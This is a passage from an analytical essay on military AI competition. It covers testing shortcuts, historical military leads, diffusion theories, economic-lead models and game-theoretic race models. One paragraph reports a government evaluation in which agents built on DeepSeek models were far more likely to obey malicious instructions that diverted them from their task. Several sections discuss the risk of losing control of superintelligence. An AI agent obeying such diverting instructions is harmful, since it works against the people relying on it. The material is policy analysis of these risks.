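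A hypothetical example shows how this uncertainty makes haste more common. Suppose a state can field a system in 36 months with full testing or in 24 months without it. Its intelligence service thinks a rival will field an equivalent after 6, 18, 30, 42 or 54 months, with equal probability. Skipping the tests changes who fields a system first only if the rival takes 30 months. If the rival is faster, the state still comes second, though it trails for a year less. If the rival is slower, the state would have come first even with full testing.

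If a government knew the rival's date and cared only about being first, it would skip the tests in one case out of five. A government that doesn't know the date has to make the same choice in all five cases, so it will skip the tests every time if it values being first highly enough.

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes a race to the bottom in which actors rush because a competitor may otherwise benefit from deploying first. Will Roper, then the US Air Force's chief acquisition officer, expressed this fear in 2020: "The only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it."

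Worst-case planning is often inconsistent, however. Planners who fear a rival's early system usually assume that it works, but a rival that has skipped its tests has an immature system too. The National Security Commission on AI predicted that Russia and China would probably test their systems less rigorously than the United States, and that those systems might be unsafe or unreliable. That is a good reason to worry about accidents, but it weakens the case for hurrying, because an unreliable enemy weapon reduces L, the loss from lacking an equivalent. L remains above zero because even a poor system may beat an opponent with nothing to match it, as Robert Work implied when he asked about machines that decide fast but badly.

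### Not knowing one's own failure rate

States also have to guess how often their own untested systems will fail. Scharre points out that nobody knew beforehand that the V-22 tiltrotor aircraft would crash four times during development, so the Pentagon never decided that it was worth 30 deaths.

Short tests push officials towards optimism, whereas ignorance alone could as easily make them too pessimistic. A system that fails on average once in 50 uses will get through 20 trials without a failure about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and officials will then read a report of perfect performance. Yet 20 trials without a failure rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 14 per cent.

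Competition between suppliers makes the bias worse. If five suppliers offer systems that each fail one time in ten, and each system gets twenty trials, there is a 48 per cent chance that at least one will pass every trial. Officials will naturally buy that one, believing it is the best, though it passed by luck and is no more reliable than the others.

If several states have equally good systems and each has to guess how often its own will fail, the state with the most optimistic guess is likely to field its system first. Its rivals see that the system is in service but not how optimistic the guess was, and may conclude that the technology is ready.

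### Caution that rivals cannot see

To a rival, a state that spends an extra year on tests looks the same as one that has fallen behind or is hiding a finished weapon. The rival therefore has no reason to slow down in return, and only the cautious state is disadvantaged by waiting.

Promising to test carefully doesn't solve this problem, since a state that planned to cut its tests could make the same promise. Scharre thought that costly signals, such as building test facilities or funding AI safety research, might persuade rivals better because a state would be unlikely to pay for them unless it was serious. He also suggested that states voluntarily disclose how they test, though he expected them to withhold some technical details.

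Governments have a military reason to withhold AI safety knowledge from rivals. CSET's *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* warns that cooperation on safety may make machine learning more reliable, and so help strategic competitors field military AI more quickly and effectively. Governments may therefore be least willing to share the most useful test methods.

Without such evidence, each side has to infer the other's standards from what it says and does. American writers often assume that Chinese and Russian standards are lower. A Chinese planner who reads Hegseth's instruction to accept "imperfect alignment" could easily make the same assumption about the United States.

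### Deadlines and prestige

The argument so far holds even if officials are sensible and only lack information. Scharre added that institutional pressure can lead organisations to distort their own view of risk, which scholars have cited as a cause of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets, and each safe landing made that damage seem more acceptable.

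How a military measures success can add to this pressure. Abou-Elias and Hartung objected in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy measures success by speed of adoption rather than reliability or performance. This is an overstatement because the strategy also includes mission metrics, but a monthly report on deployment speed does give an office a reason to treat an ambiguous test result as a pass.

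After the Gulf War of 1991, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that laser-guided weapons could destroy one target with one bomb. Congress's auditors found that forces had delivered, on average, 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target they destroyed. The laser-guided weapons had been useful, but far less precise than claimed. If officials overestimate how well an AI system works in the same way, they will also overestimate what they lose by waiting to field it.

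Leaders may also want to be first for the prestige it brings at home. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argued that talk of a race survives partly because politicians prefer simple stories. One of his examples is Senator Ted Cruz, who announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" by saying that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". A leader gets credit for a new weapon as soon as it is unveiled, but the public does not see the accidents that testing prevents, and an accident caused by a skipped test may happen under the next leader.

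The evidence for prestige as a motive is thin. Abiri inferred it from public speeches, and he was writing about laws for AI companies rather than weapons tests. Seeking prestige may also do little harm where a parade is enough, because a leader can show off a prototype without fielding it.

### How a slow bureaucracy can still rush

One objection is that armed forces are notoriously slow. Scharre attributed their lag behind private companies partly to a lack of feedback, since companies learn from the market how their products perform, while armed forces in peacetime have no realistic contest to learn from.

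He answered the objection by arguing that a programme can move slowly through one stage of adoption and rush another. The F-35 fighter, for example, took 25 years to reach operational service but went into production before its first test flight. He concluded that a slow bureaucracy is "no defense against shoddy testing and premature fielding".

Delays earlier in a programme can also cause testing to be rushed. Much of the testing comes near the end, so if contracts and software slip by a year and the fielding date doesn't move, a planned 18-month test shrinks to six months, while the programme still appears to be on time. The lack of peacetime feedback then makes it less likely that anyone will notice the missing tests before a war.

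Critics of racing can therefore accept much of what Hegseth and Stanley say about slow contracting, as long as testers get some of the time saved.

### How much time safeguards cost

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gave the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that a state should put off safety rules until it has an unassailable lead. He argued that this makes sense only if three premises are all true: a burst of speed produces a durable lead, safeguards take enough time to matter in the race, and reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

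Not every argument for early fielding depends on all three premises. Ukraine can benefit from a drone that gives it an edge for only three months, so it does not need a lasting lead. The second premise is harder to avoid, because skipping a safeguard gains nothing if the safeguard takes no time.

The result of the formula introduced earlier depends heavily on this premise, because q, the chance of needing the capability during the testing period, falls as tests get shorter. Suppose the chance of needing the capability is 10 per cent a year and the other values are unchanged. If tests take a year, the state should skip them, as in the earlier table. If they take a month, q drops below 1 per cent and the gain from fielding now drops to about 0.6, against a loss of 5, so the state should test. The gain and the loss are equal when tests take a little over eight months.

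The second premise is that safeguards slow development a great deal, which Abiri confusingly calls the "low drag" assumption. He thinks this is mostly wrong, but his evidence is civilian. China has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023. According to Abiri, most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standardised. However, regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months. This is good evidence that Chinese developers face rules, but weaker evidence that safeguards cause little delay, since some opponents of regulation say that AI capabilities double every six months.

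British financial regulators let companies try new products under supervision in a "sandbox", which cut the time to authorisation by 40 per cent. In the United States, the median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade after a 2012 law. Abiri credits clear rules, fixed deadlines and enough resources for reviewers. He concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by over $50 billion a year.

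The drug figures cover only the time regulators spend reviewing an application. The trials that produce the evidence come first, and they often take years. With weapons, too, a government can safely cut the time spent waiting for an official's decision, because waiting adds nothing to what anyone knows about the system. Time spent gathering evidence is harder to cut. At ten live trials a day, it takes 300 days to run the 3,000 trials needed to support a claim of one failure in a thousand uses. Ten test sites could finish them in 30 days, but any trials that need snow would still have to wait for winter.

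Abiri's examples show that states can shorten reviews without lowering standards, but not that thorough weapons tests are quick. Stanley complained about security approvals that took up to 18 months, but that time may have included useful checks as well as waiting in queues. If a government knew how much of the delay came from each, it could shorten the wait without losing the checks.

### Soldiers' interest in reliable weapons

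Scharre accepted that armed forces have strong reasons to resist pressure to cut tests, because their own people suffer when equipment fails. Military specifications often make equipment tougher than its civilian equivalent, even when this adds size and weight. He thought armed forces might manage the risks of AI more or less satisfactorily if they faced no competition.

But militaries also tolerate accidents that few civilian employers would. Scharre counted more than 5,000 American service members who died in accidents outside war between 2006 and 2020. Accidents of all kinds caused nearly 32 per cent of deaths in the US forces during those years. Commanders regard some of these deaths as a tragic but unavoidable part of preparing for war, and they may accept more if they think a rival is ahead. The people who set the deadlines will also rarely use the weapon themselves.

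Soldiers' interest in reliability also does little to protect them from faults that only an enemy will look for. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) describes a test in which marines hidden in a cardboard box approached an autonomous weapon without its sensors detecting them. Users who never tried this might have trusted the weapon for years.

### Whether warnings feed the race

Critics of racing may also spread the idea they are warning against. In 2015, AI and robotics researchers wrote in an open letter that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". A general who believed them might decide to start early. Scharre's own essay for Foreign Affairs was subtitled "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race", though he rejected the phrase "AI arms race" two years later.

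His later position partly answers the objection. He wanted governments to talk openly about the risks of competition without telling their rivals that a race was under way, which is difficult in practice. The National Security Commission on AI, for example, advised American officials to emphasise the danger of deploying unsafe systems, but it also predicted that China and Russia would probably test less. A reader could take that prediction as a reason for care or as proof that the rivals were already rushing.

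Critics' warnings are unlikely to be the main source of the belief in a race, though. Officials have their own reasons to talk about one, including winning budgets and speeding up a slow bureaucracy. If critics stopped issuing warnings, officials would still have those reasons, and the public would hear less about the value of testing.

### When uncertainty favours delay

Uncertainty about technology can also be a reason to wait for more information. Plummer, a former Pentagon official who now works for an advocacy group, drew this lesson from earlier American attempts at military revolution. In the 1950s the US Army reorganised into "Pentomic" divisions of five battle groups each, designed for a nuclear battlefield. The battle groups proved too small for prolonged combat. The transformation took nearly a decade, during which the army was less ready for real missions. In the early 2000s the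 army began redesigning its forces around the automated and unmanned vehicles of its Future Combat Systems programme. The technology didn't mature, and the cancelled programme cost tens of billions of dollars.

Both cases involved redesigning a whole army, which is much harder to reverse than issuing a new program to a few units. Plummer also picked failures, and a list of militaries that adopted the tank or the aircraft carrier too late would support the opposite conclusion. His examples do show that leaders can be wrong about a technology's usefulness as well as its reliability.

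Another calculation shows when it is better to wait. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a new system is sound and worth 10 to the state that fields it, and a 20 per cent chance that it has a serious flaw and is worth −20. Fielding it now is worth 4 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20). A year of testing reveals whether it is sound, but reduces the value of a sound system by 2. The state then fields it only if it is sound, so waiting is worth 6.4 on average (0.8 × 8). The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

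| Assumption | Field now | Test for a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4 | 6.4 | Test first |
| A year's delay costs 6 instead of 2 | 4 | 3.2 | Field now |
| Early withdrawal limits the cost of a flaw to 4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | Field now |
| Tests detect only a quarter of flawed systems | 4 | 3.4 | Field now |

Uncertainty favours delay when tests can find the flaw, the flaw would do irreversible damage, and a rival would gain little in the meantime. It favours haste when a late system would be nearly worthless, forces can easily withdraw a bad one, or only real use will reveal its faults. The last condition is a problem for critics of racing. If Danzig is right that even careful states will be surprised by what they build, longer testing may not be worthwhile, and limiting the damage from failure becomes more important.

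Plummer's advice fits these results fairly well. He wants the Pentagon to use AI now where it is already proven, such as in logistics, data analysis and administration. He wants an independent team to try to break a system before it enters a kill chain. He also favours more field experiments, so that soldiers can find faults before the Pentagon commits to buying a system.

The hardest decisions concern weapons for which both delay and failure would be very harmful. If the loss from a year's delay is 6 and the loss from a flaw is 20, fielding now is worth 4 and testing first is worth 3.2, so the state should field now. If the loss from a flaw is 30, fielding now is worth only 2, and the state should test first. A government in a race would have to guess at both losses, because the loss from delay depends on its rival's progress and the loss from a flaw depends on a defect it hasn't yet found.

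## The case that an early lead is short-lived, and the evidence on how long leads last

How much a state loses by delaying a year depends on how long a rival would stay ahead. Sceptics accept that AI will matter in war, but they expect most military leads in it to be short. If they are right, a state that rushes gives up safety for very little gain.

### Money, organisation and the aircraft carrier

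Horowitz explains the spread of military innovations with adoption-capacity theory, which he applied to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. According to the theory, the spread of an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the technology has a commercial market. Reorganisation is hardest when an innovation changes what a force sees as its main task, or threatens the standing of the people who run the force, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

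Expensive innovations that fit existing habits favour rich, established forces, while cheap but disruptive ones favour newcomers, who have less to disrupt. Few states master innovations that are both expensive and disruptive, and those that do can keep their advantage for a long time.

Horowitz gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the British navy invented in 1918. British admirals had built their careers on battleships and wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield whose planes carried out attacks themselves. Britain gained little from being first, and the two navies that reorganised around the carrier transformed naval warfare.

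Their advantage over everyone else lasted. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. By 2018, the Chinese navy had worked on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent. The history of the carrier is therefore good evidence against the value of inventing first, but it gives some support to those who want forces to start using AI early, because skill at carrier operations took years of practice.

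Horowitz thought AI might spread much faster than aircraft carriers did. Railways had great military value in the nineteenth century, but merchants wanted them too, so many countries soon built dense networks and no army could keep a lasting edge in railways themselves. Companies have similar reasons to copy each other's AI. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, but running it afterward takes far less, and software is easier to copy than a ship.

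Horowitz also described a future in which AI spreads slowly. Software that coordinates a whole battle has no obvious civilian counterpart, and military systems need protection against jamming and deception that a shopping website does not. If only the richest countries can afford to train AI, early adopters could gain a substantial advantage. Horowitz did not say which future was more likely. The Pentagon's use of commercial models for office work fits the future in which AI spreads quickly, while its plans for AI agents in battle management may fit the slower one.

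Rapid diffusion would still leave states under pressure to hurry, because they would "feel like they have to race just to keep up". Horowitz later joined Dumbacher and Kahn in defending buying weapons faster despite the greater risk. The two positions are compatible, since someone who doubts that a lead lasts can still worry about falling behind.

### Spreading a technology through an economy

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology shifts the balance of power when it spreads through a whole economy, which takes decades. The country that invents it, or dominates the most glamorous new industry, does not necessarily gain the most.

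In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemistry and much other science, but the United States overtook its rivals in productivity. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across many American industries. American colleges trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could use these methods. A century later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but it did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

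Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to armed forces, using electricity as their main comparison. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) interprets Ding and Dafoe's model to mean that a state can remain competitive without being at the technological forefront, as long as AI improves gradually.

If Ding is right, a year spent testing a weapon makes almost no difference to a country's long-term power, and training more engineers would increase that power far more. But his theory explains the rise and decline of nations over decades, and a government that expects an attack soon cannot wait for its engineering colleges to expand. The theory therefore weakens the claim that AI will decide who dominates the century more than it weakens the claim that troops need a particular system now.

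### Why intelligence may win fewer battles than expected

A third sceptic is Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) argued that if one country got AGI first, its military gains would be real but smaller than most people expect, because wars between capable opponents are hard to win.

Opponents in war try to be unpredictable, which limits what intelligence can achieve. Against someone who plays rock, paper, scissors at random, even a perfect player wins only a third of the rounds on average. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on deceiving the French and British about where the main attack would come. If they had realised sooner, they might have cut off the German army. Weisiger thinks an AGI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail.

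He applied similar reasoning to the "wonder weapon" that Mitre described to the Senate. An AGI might be far better than people at cyberattacks, but it would have no reliable way into computers physically disconnected from outside networks. It could not safely disarm a nuclear power either, because a single surviving missile could do intolerable damage. On the battlefield, opponents respond to whatever is hurting them most. As drone use has grown in Ukraine, both sides have turned to jamming and simple nets. An army that relied on AI-controlled drones would lose many of them and could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them.

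Weisiger also expects a military AGI to have blind spots, especially early in its deployment, because current AI combines impressive abilities with unexpected basic failures. Motivated enemies would look for them. The first state to field such a system would be the first to suffer from its faults, and rivals could learn by watching.

His argument applies mainly to contests between advanced militaries. He expects AI to widen the gap between modern armies and unprepared ones, so a strong state might gain a great deal against a weak neighbour. He says he is not qualified to judge how soon AGI will arrive, but his forecast assumes that it would have odd weaknesses, as today's AI does. People who expect a decisive breakthrough would dispute that assumption.

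### Five early leads

The table gives some historical evidence on how long military leads last. Each lead runs from a weapon's first use or commissioning to the date a major rival used, tested or commissioned something comparable.

| Innovation | First | Rival's equivalent | Lead | What the lead bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Dreadnought | December 1906 | German battleship Nassau, October 1909 | Nearly 3 years | A head start in building a new type of battleship |
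| Chlorine gas at Ypres | 22 April 1915 | British gas at Loos, 25 September 1915 | 5 months | A few kilometres of ground |
| Tanks on the Somme | 15 September 1916 | German A7V tank, 21 March 1918 | 18 months | One village and about two kilometres of ground |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | Soviet test, 29 August 1949 | 4 years | A part in Japan's surrender, but little in later disputes |
| Stealth aircraft | October 1983 | Chinese J-20, 2017 | Over 30 years | Attacks on heavily defended targets in 1991 without loss |

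HMS Dreadnought carried ten heavy guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and it was faster. It also made Britain's large fleet of older battleships obsolete, so Germany could start the new contest less far behind. Britain still had more dreadnoughts than Germany in 1914, mainly because it had built more of them each year. HMS Dreadnought's designers made at least one mistake in their hurry or inexperience. They put the mast from which officers directed the guns behind a funnel, where hot smoke often made the lookout position unusable.

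Waiting might not have preserved the British advantage, though. American and Japanese designers were already working on ships with many heavy guns, so another navy would probably have built one first within a few years and ended the dominance of the old type of battleship.

At Ypres, the German army released chlorine from thousands of cylinders and opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line. German commanders had treated the attack largely as a trial and did not have enough reserves nearby to exploit the gap. Allied troops soon had improvised masks, and five months later the British also attacked with gas, some of which blew back over their own trenches. Chlorine was an ordinary industrial chemical, so the British could copy the weapon quickly, as Horowitz's theory would predict.

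The German army had already learned that weather can make a new weapon ineffective. In January 1915 it fired tear-gas shells at Russian troops at Bolimów, but the liquid failed to vaporise properly in the cold.

Britain had 49 tanks for the attack on the Somme in September 1916, and breakdowns and mud kept about a third of them from reaching their starting points. Ernest Swinton, an officer who had helped create the tank, had advised against using the first few before the army had enough for a large surprise attack. In November 1917 the army used more than 400 at Cambrai and advanced several kilometres in a day, though German counter-attacks soon recovered most of the ground.

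The tank case also supports the argument that armies learn by using a new weapon. Crews on the Somme discovered faults that designers corrected in later models. Germany responded slowly and built only about twenty A7V tanks. France first used its tanks in April 1917, so Britain could not have kept the idea secret for much longer anyway. By 1940 both sides had tanks, radios and aircraft, and Horowitz credits Germany's victory in France to a better way of combining them.

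For four years the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, the most powerful weapon in history at the time. Historians still argue about how much the bomb contributed to Japan's surrender. The monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948. The American arsenal was small, with 13 unassembled bombs in mid-1947. The first Soviet test ended the monopoly but did not make the two sides equal, because the United States had more bombs for many years afterwards.

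American officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953. The Soviets tested their first one in August 1949. Katzke and Futerman note that spies had helped them, and argue that an AI project would leak too.

Stealth is the clearest case of a lead that remained useful for years. The F-117, an aircraft designed to be hard for radar to detect, entered American service in 1983, and in 1991 it attacked heavily defended targets in Iraq without loss. The Pentagon claimed it had hit its targets 80 per cent of the time. Congress's auditors put the figure at 41 to 60 per cent, which still made it highly effective. Horowitz calls stealth an outlier that has been harder to copy than other military technologies of the past few hundred years. It had no commercial market and depended on a great deal of secret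 knowledge.

The United States was able to take its time with the F-117 because no rival was close behind. The first of two small demonstrators flew in 1977, and both crashed during the trials. The finished aircraft then spent more than seven years in service before its first major war.

Five hand-picked cases cannot show how long an average lead lasts, but they suggest that haste is most useful when a state can turn a brief advantage into a lasting victory. A one-year test would use up about 3 per cent of a thirty-year lead. It would use up all of a five-month lead, but a lead that short may not be worth much unless it leads to such a victory. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, so it did not matter that others would later learn to fight in the same way. The gas attack at Ypres might have achieved more if enough troops had been ready to follow it.

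### From a gap between models to a gap between armies

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best models of any kind by an average of about three months. The estimates that The Cipher Brief cited in March fall in the same range.

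The size of the gap depends on the test. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The American models did better on most tests, particularly in software engineering and cybersecurity. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as the American agents to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. Companies have since replaced these models, but the comparison shows that models with similar general ability can differ widely in their resistance to such instructions, which matters greatly in war.

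A lead of a few months can persist for years. If China matches each American model after seven months, no single model gives the United States a lasting advantage, but the United States may still be seven months ahead in ten years. The value of that lead depends on the speed of progress. If performance at some military task doubles every year, a seven-month lead makes the leader about 1.5 times as good as its rival, and if it doubles every four months, about 3.4 times as good. Sceptics who cite the small gap therefore also have to show that the progress made in those months makes little difference in battle.

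For armed forces, the time between a model's release and its use by troops matters as much as the release date:

**Lead in the field = lead in models + rival's adoption time − own adoption time**

Suppose American companies are seven months ahead, the Pentagon takes 18 months to put a model into service, and China's army takes 12. The American military's lead is then one month. If the Pentagon takes 12 months and China's army 18, the lead grows to 13 months. These adoption times are illustrative.

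This calculation supports the case for early fielding, because slow adoption can waste a lead that companies spent billions of dollars to gain. But cutting a month from a queue adds as much to the lead as cutting a month from testing, with much less risk. The formula also leaves out whether the system works. An army that fields a model a month early and then withdraws it for repairs may end up behind.

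Dates also leave out much of what makes AI useful to soldiers. A small drone may not have the power or the radio link to use the largest models, so it may depend on a simpler program that several countries can build. A model that plans attacks needs accurate data about friendly and enemy forces. Commanders have to know when to trust its advice, and they need enough ammunition to act on it. An army with an older model may have better data, more ammunition, and commanders who are better at judging the model's advice.

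### When a lead could feed itself

The historical cases may be a poor guide if AI can help to produce better AI. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post about a RAND report of the same name, accepts that commanding technological leads have always eroded. Britain lost its monopoly on machinery, and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, seemed to continue the pattern. But countries with equally good models may get very different economic results from them, and RAND's report examines when such a difference would grow.

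*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two economies, a leader and a follower, after AGI arrives. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it. Imitation tends to close these gaps. Other effects widen them: using AI produces data that improve it, better AI encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Sytsma calls a lead decisive when the widening effects are strong enough to make it grow by itself.

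A simplified version of one of his conditions shows how this works when hardware is plentiful. Let *a* be the yearly rate at which a lead in use adds to the lead in quality, and *b* the rate at which a lead in quality adds to the lead in use. Let *c* and *d* be the rates at which imitation wears away each lead. Then a small lead grows if:

**ab > cd**

If *c* and *d* are both 0.14, each lead would halve in about five years without reinforcement. With *a* and *b* both at 0.10, *ab* is 0.01 and *cd* is about 0.02, so the follower catches up. With *a* and *b* both at 0.20, *ab* is 0.04 and the lead grows, even if AI does not improve itself.

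If hardware is scarce, a lead can also grow because the leader earns more, buys more chips and data centres, uses its AI more widely and learns more from that use, which raises its income again. The shortage slows the leader at first, but it can later hold back the follower, which cannot afford enough hardware. Sytsma also considered an "intelligence explosion", in which better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI. In his model, this can widen the gap even when the other effects are weak.

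He ran 4,000 simulations with different assumptions, giving the leader an initial advantage that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In 20 to 24 per cent of the runs, depending on the conditions, the economies moved back towards equality. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. In the remaining runs the gap widened slowly, and the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

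The length of the initial head start barely affected how often the economies converged, which depended mostly on the effects that followed the early lead. It mainly affected the size of the gap. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46 per cent with a three-month head start to 62 per cent with a two-year one.

These percentages, however, depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not probabilities. An intelligence explosion was present in 96 per cent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Sytsma drew the number that controls it evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, and any positive value counts as an explosion, so about five in eight runs were set up to include one. Nearly 80 per cent of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. The 5 per cent figure is therefore more relevant for anyone who doubts that AI will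 rapidly improve itself.

Sytsma says that some of the most important numbers in his model have no precedent, including how much AI improves through use. He assumed that AGI can replace human labour perfectly and that countries can deploy it reliably, and he left out accidents, misuse and loss of control. The model therefore cannot show that a state should use AGI before it is reliable.

Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to reach a 100-fold gap. A government worried about this outcome would care most about computing power, research and the use of AI across its economy. Cutting six months from the testing of a targeting system would do little for any of them. So even if there is a strong case for racing to develop AI, it gives little reason to field untested weapons.

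The simulations also suggest that followers should act early. In one set, the follower began trying to restrict the leader's hardware and technology once the leader was five times as rich. Strong measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 per cent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 per cent of those with one. Sytsma modelled measures such as trade controls, but a desperate government might also consider bombing.

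### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that an attack is a serious danger because a decisive lead would be so valuable. They consider a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask how a rival would respond.

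Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it arrived suddenly, since other states could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, probably by finding or disabling the weapons a rival would use to retaliate. A nuclear-armed rival would see an American project that might do this as a threat to its survival. The rival might then attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, gambling that a cyberattack or a limited strike would not lead to nuclear war.

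A state could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would have much less reason to race against them. It could try to hide the project, but its energy use, construction and movement of researchers would be hard to conceal. Its rivals might also hold back because they expected to win. That would require a very close race, in which nobody had time to spare for safety. Spying by rivals might also reduce the risk of attack by letting them keep up, but it would destroy the lead the project was meant to create.

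This is a problem for supporters of a race at either pace of AI progress. Ding's account suggests that a lead will be modest if AI advances gradually, while trying to gain a lead may start a war if AI advances suddenly enough to make that lead decisive. Sytsma's model partly avoids this problem, because an economic lead can grow gradually without ever crossing an obvious military threshold. Katzke and Futerman reply that rivals would see such a lead coming and interfere early.

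They add that fast progress makes the technology harder to control and that a winning project could give a few people enormous power at home. To show why a state might accept these dangers, they imagine that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will go ahead. A government could therefore knowingly field an immature system more dangerous than any built before.

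Katzke and Futerman think two states can escape a race to superintelligence by verifying that neither is building it. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their explanation implies that if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, although their printed table reverses these two payoffs. With the payoffs implied by the explanation, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

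The threshold is that low because the reward for racing alone is small. If racing alone were worth more than 10, each state would want to race whatever the other did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how another group at RAND modelled competition over AGI. The disagreement is therefore about how good it would be to win. Katzke and Futerman put the value so low mainly because they expect victory to bring war, loss of control or tyranny.

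### Whether a rival would really attack

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) share much of this concern but are less certain that a race would lead to a preventive attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and the two leading countries in AI both have nuclear weapons. Either country seems unlikely to start a war over an activity that looks harmless from outside.

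They think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it. A race could turn a crisis there into a war even if nobody had planned to attack a data centre.

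Rendall and colleagues also question an argument that a lead would make AI safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. The history of stealth gives his idea some support, since the F-117's designers could take their time. But the plan works only if China does not attack first and American leaders slow down once they are ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would slow down, because it has shown little interest in whether superintelligence is properly aligned.

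They are not convinced that China is racing towards superintelligence. They see no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they cite research that traces claims of China racing mostly to American sources. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed conditional sales of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China. However, public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, and China could start racing if it came to believe that the United States was doing so.

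Weisiger likewise thought that military AI would destabilise politics only if leaders believed exaggerated claims about its effects. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that suggests how such a belief might affect decisions. Participants discussed how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. This was only an exercise, and people who already liked bold action may have been more inclined to believe in the advantage. But it is more direct evidence of a link between the belief and haste than speeches by national leaders are.

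A state can also prepare to survive a rival's lead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) see an all-out race, driven by belief in an enduring first-mover advantage, as a serious danger to the United States. They propose making the country's AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Submarine-launched missiles, for example, made a surprise attack less attractive because enough would survive to retaliate. If a country's AI systems could similarly survive an attack, a rival would gain less from striking them. The country would also lose less by being second for a while, which would give it more time to test its systems.

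## What formal models show about when a race lowers safety

Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma and the RAND group's prisoner's dilemma support opposite advice because the researchers chose different values for a few numbers. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, to work out how much each number matters. They solve most models of AI races by finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, even if all the players dislike the result.

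### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later ones extend. Several teams, which can stand for states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

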